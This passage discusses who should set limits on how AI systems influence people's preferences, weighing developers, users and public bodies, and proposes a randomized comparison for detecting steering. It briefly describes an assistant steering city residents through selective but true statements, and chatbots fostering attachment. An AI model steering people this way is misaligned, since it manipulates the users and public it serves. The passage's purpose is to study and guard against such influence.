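The developer is the easiest choice of judge because it already controls the system and has the data, but it is a poor choice if it earns more when people change in a particular way. For example, a company that profits from long sessions shouldn't be the only judge of whether its users have grown too attached to its chatbot.

Users could set their own limits. Diana might allow two nudges a week and cancel them whenever she likes. This suits cases where the nudges mainly affect her and she can easily reverse their effects. It works less well once a system has changed the person who sets the limits, since the converted Bob would happily remove his. A waiting period, like Alice's one-day delay before a diet restriction ends, would help with sudden changes but not with gradual ones.

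When a system affects a whole population, individual consent isn't enough. A resident can decline to use her city's AI assistant, but she still has to live with a budget that it persuaded her neighbours to support. A public body could set limits on the system's influence. To reduce the risk that the system shapes its own rules, the body could include people who rarely use the system and set the main limits before it is deployed. The limits would still need regular review, or they would lock in the opinions of whoever first wrote them.

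People would probably find it easier to agree on how an assistant may influence preferences than on which preferences people should end up with. Those who disagree about roads and clinics might all accept that the assistant shouldn't lie, make threats or exploit compulsive habits. They could then change their minds in any direction by other means. Parents, teachers and friends generally work under similar rules.

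Rules about methods don't catch all steering. The assistant could say only true things and still steer residents by mentioning every pothole and never the queue at the clinic. To check for this, the city could give a random group of residents a plain list of spending options instead of the assistant, then compare the two groups' views after a few months. A large difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because the assistant might have taught people something useful. But it would show how much influence the assistant has, and residents could then ask to see what it had been telling them.
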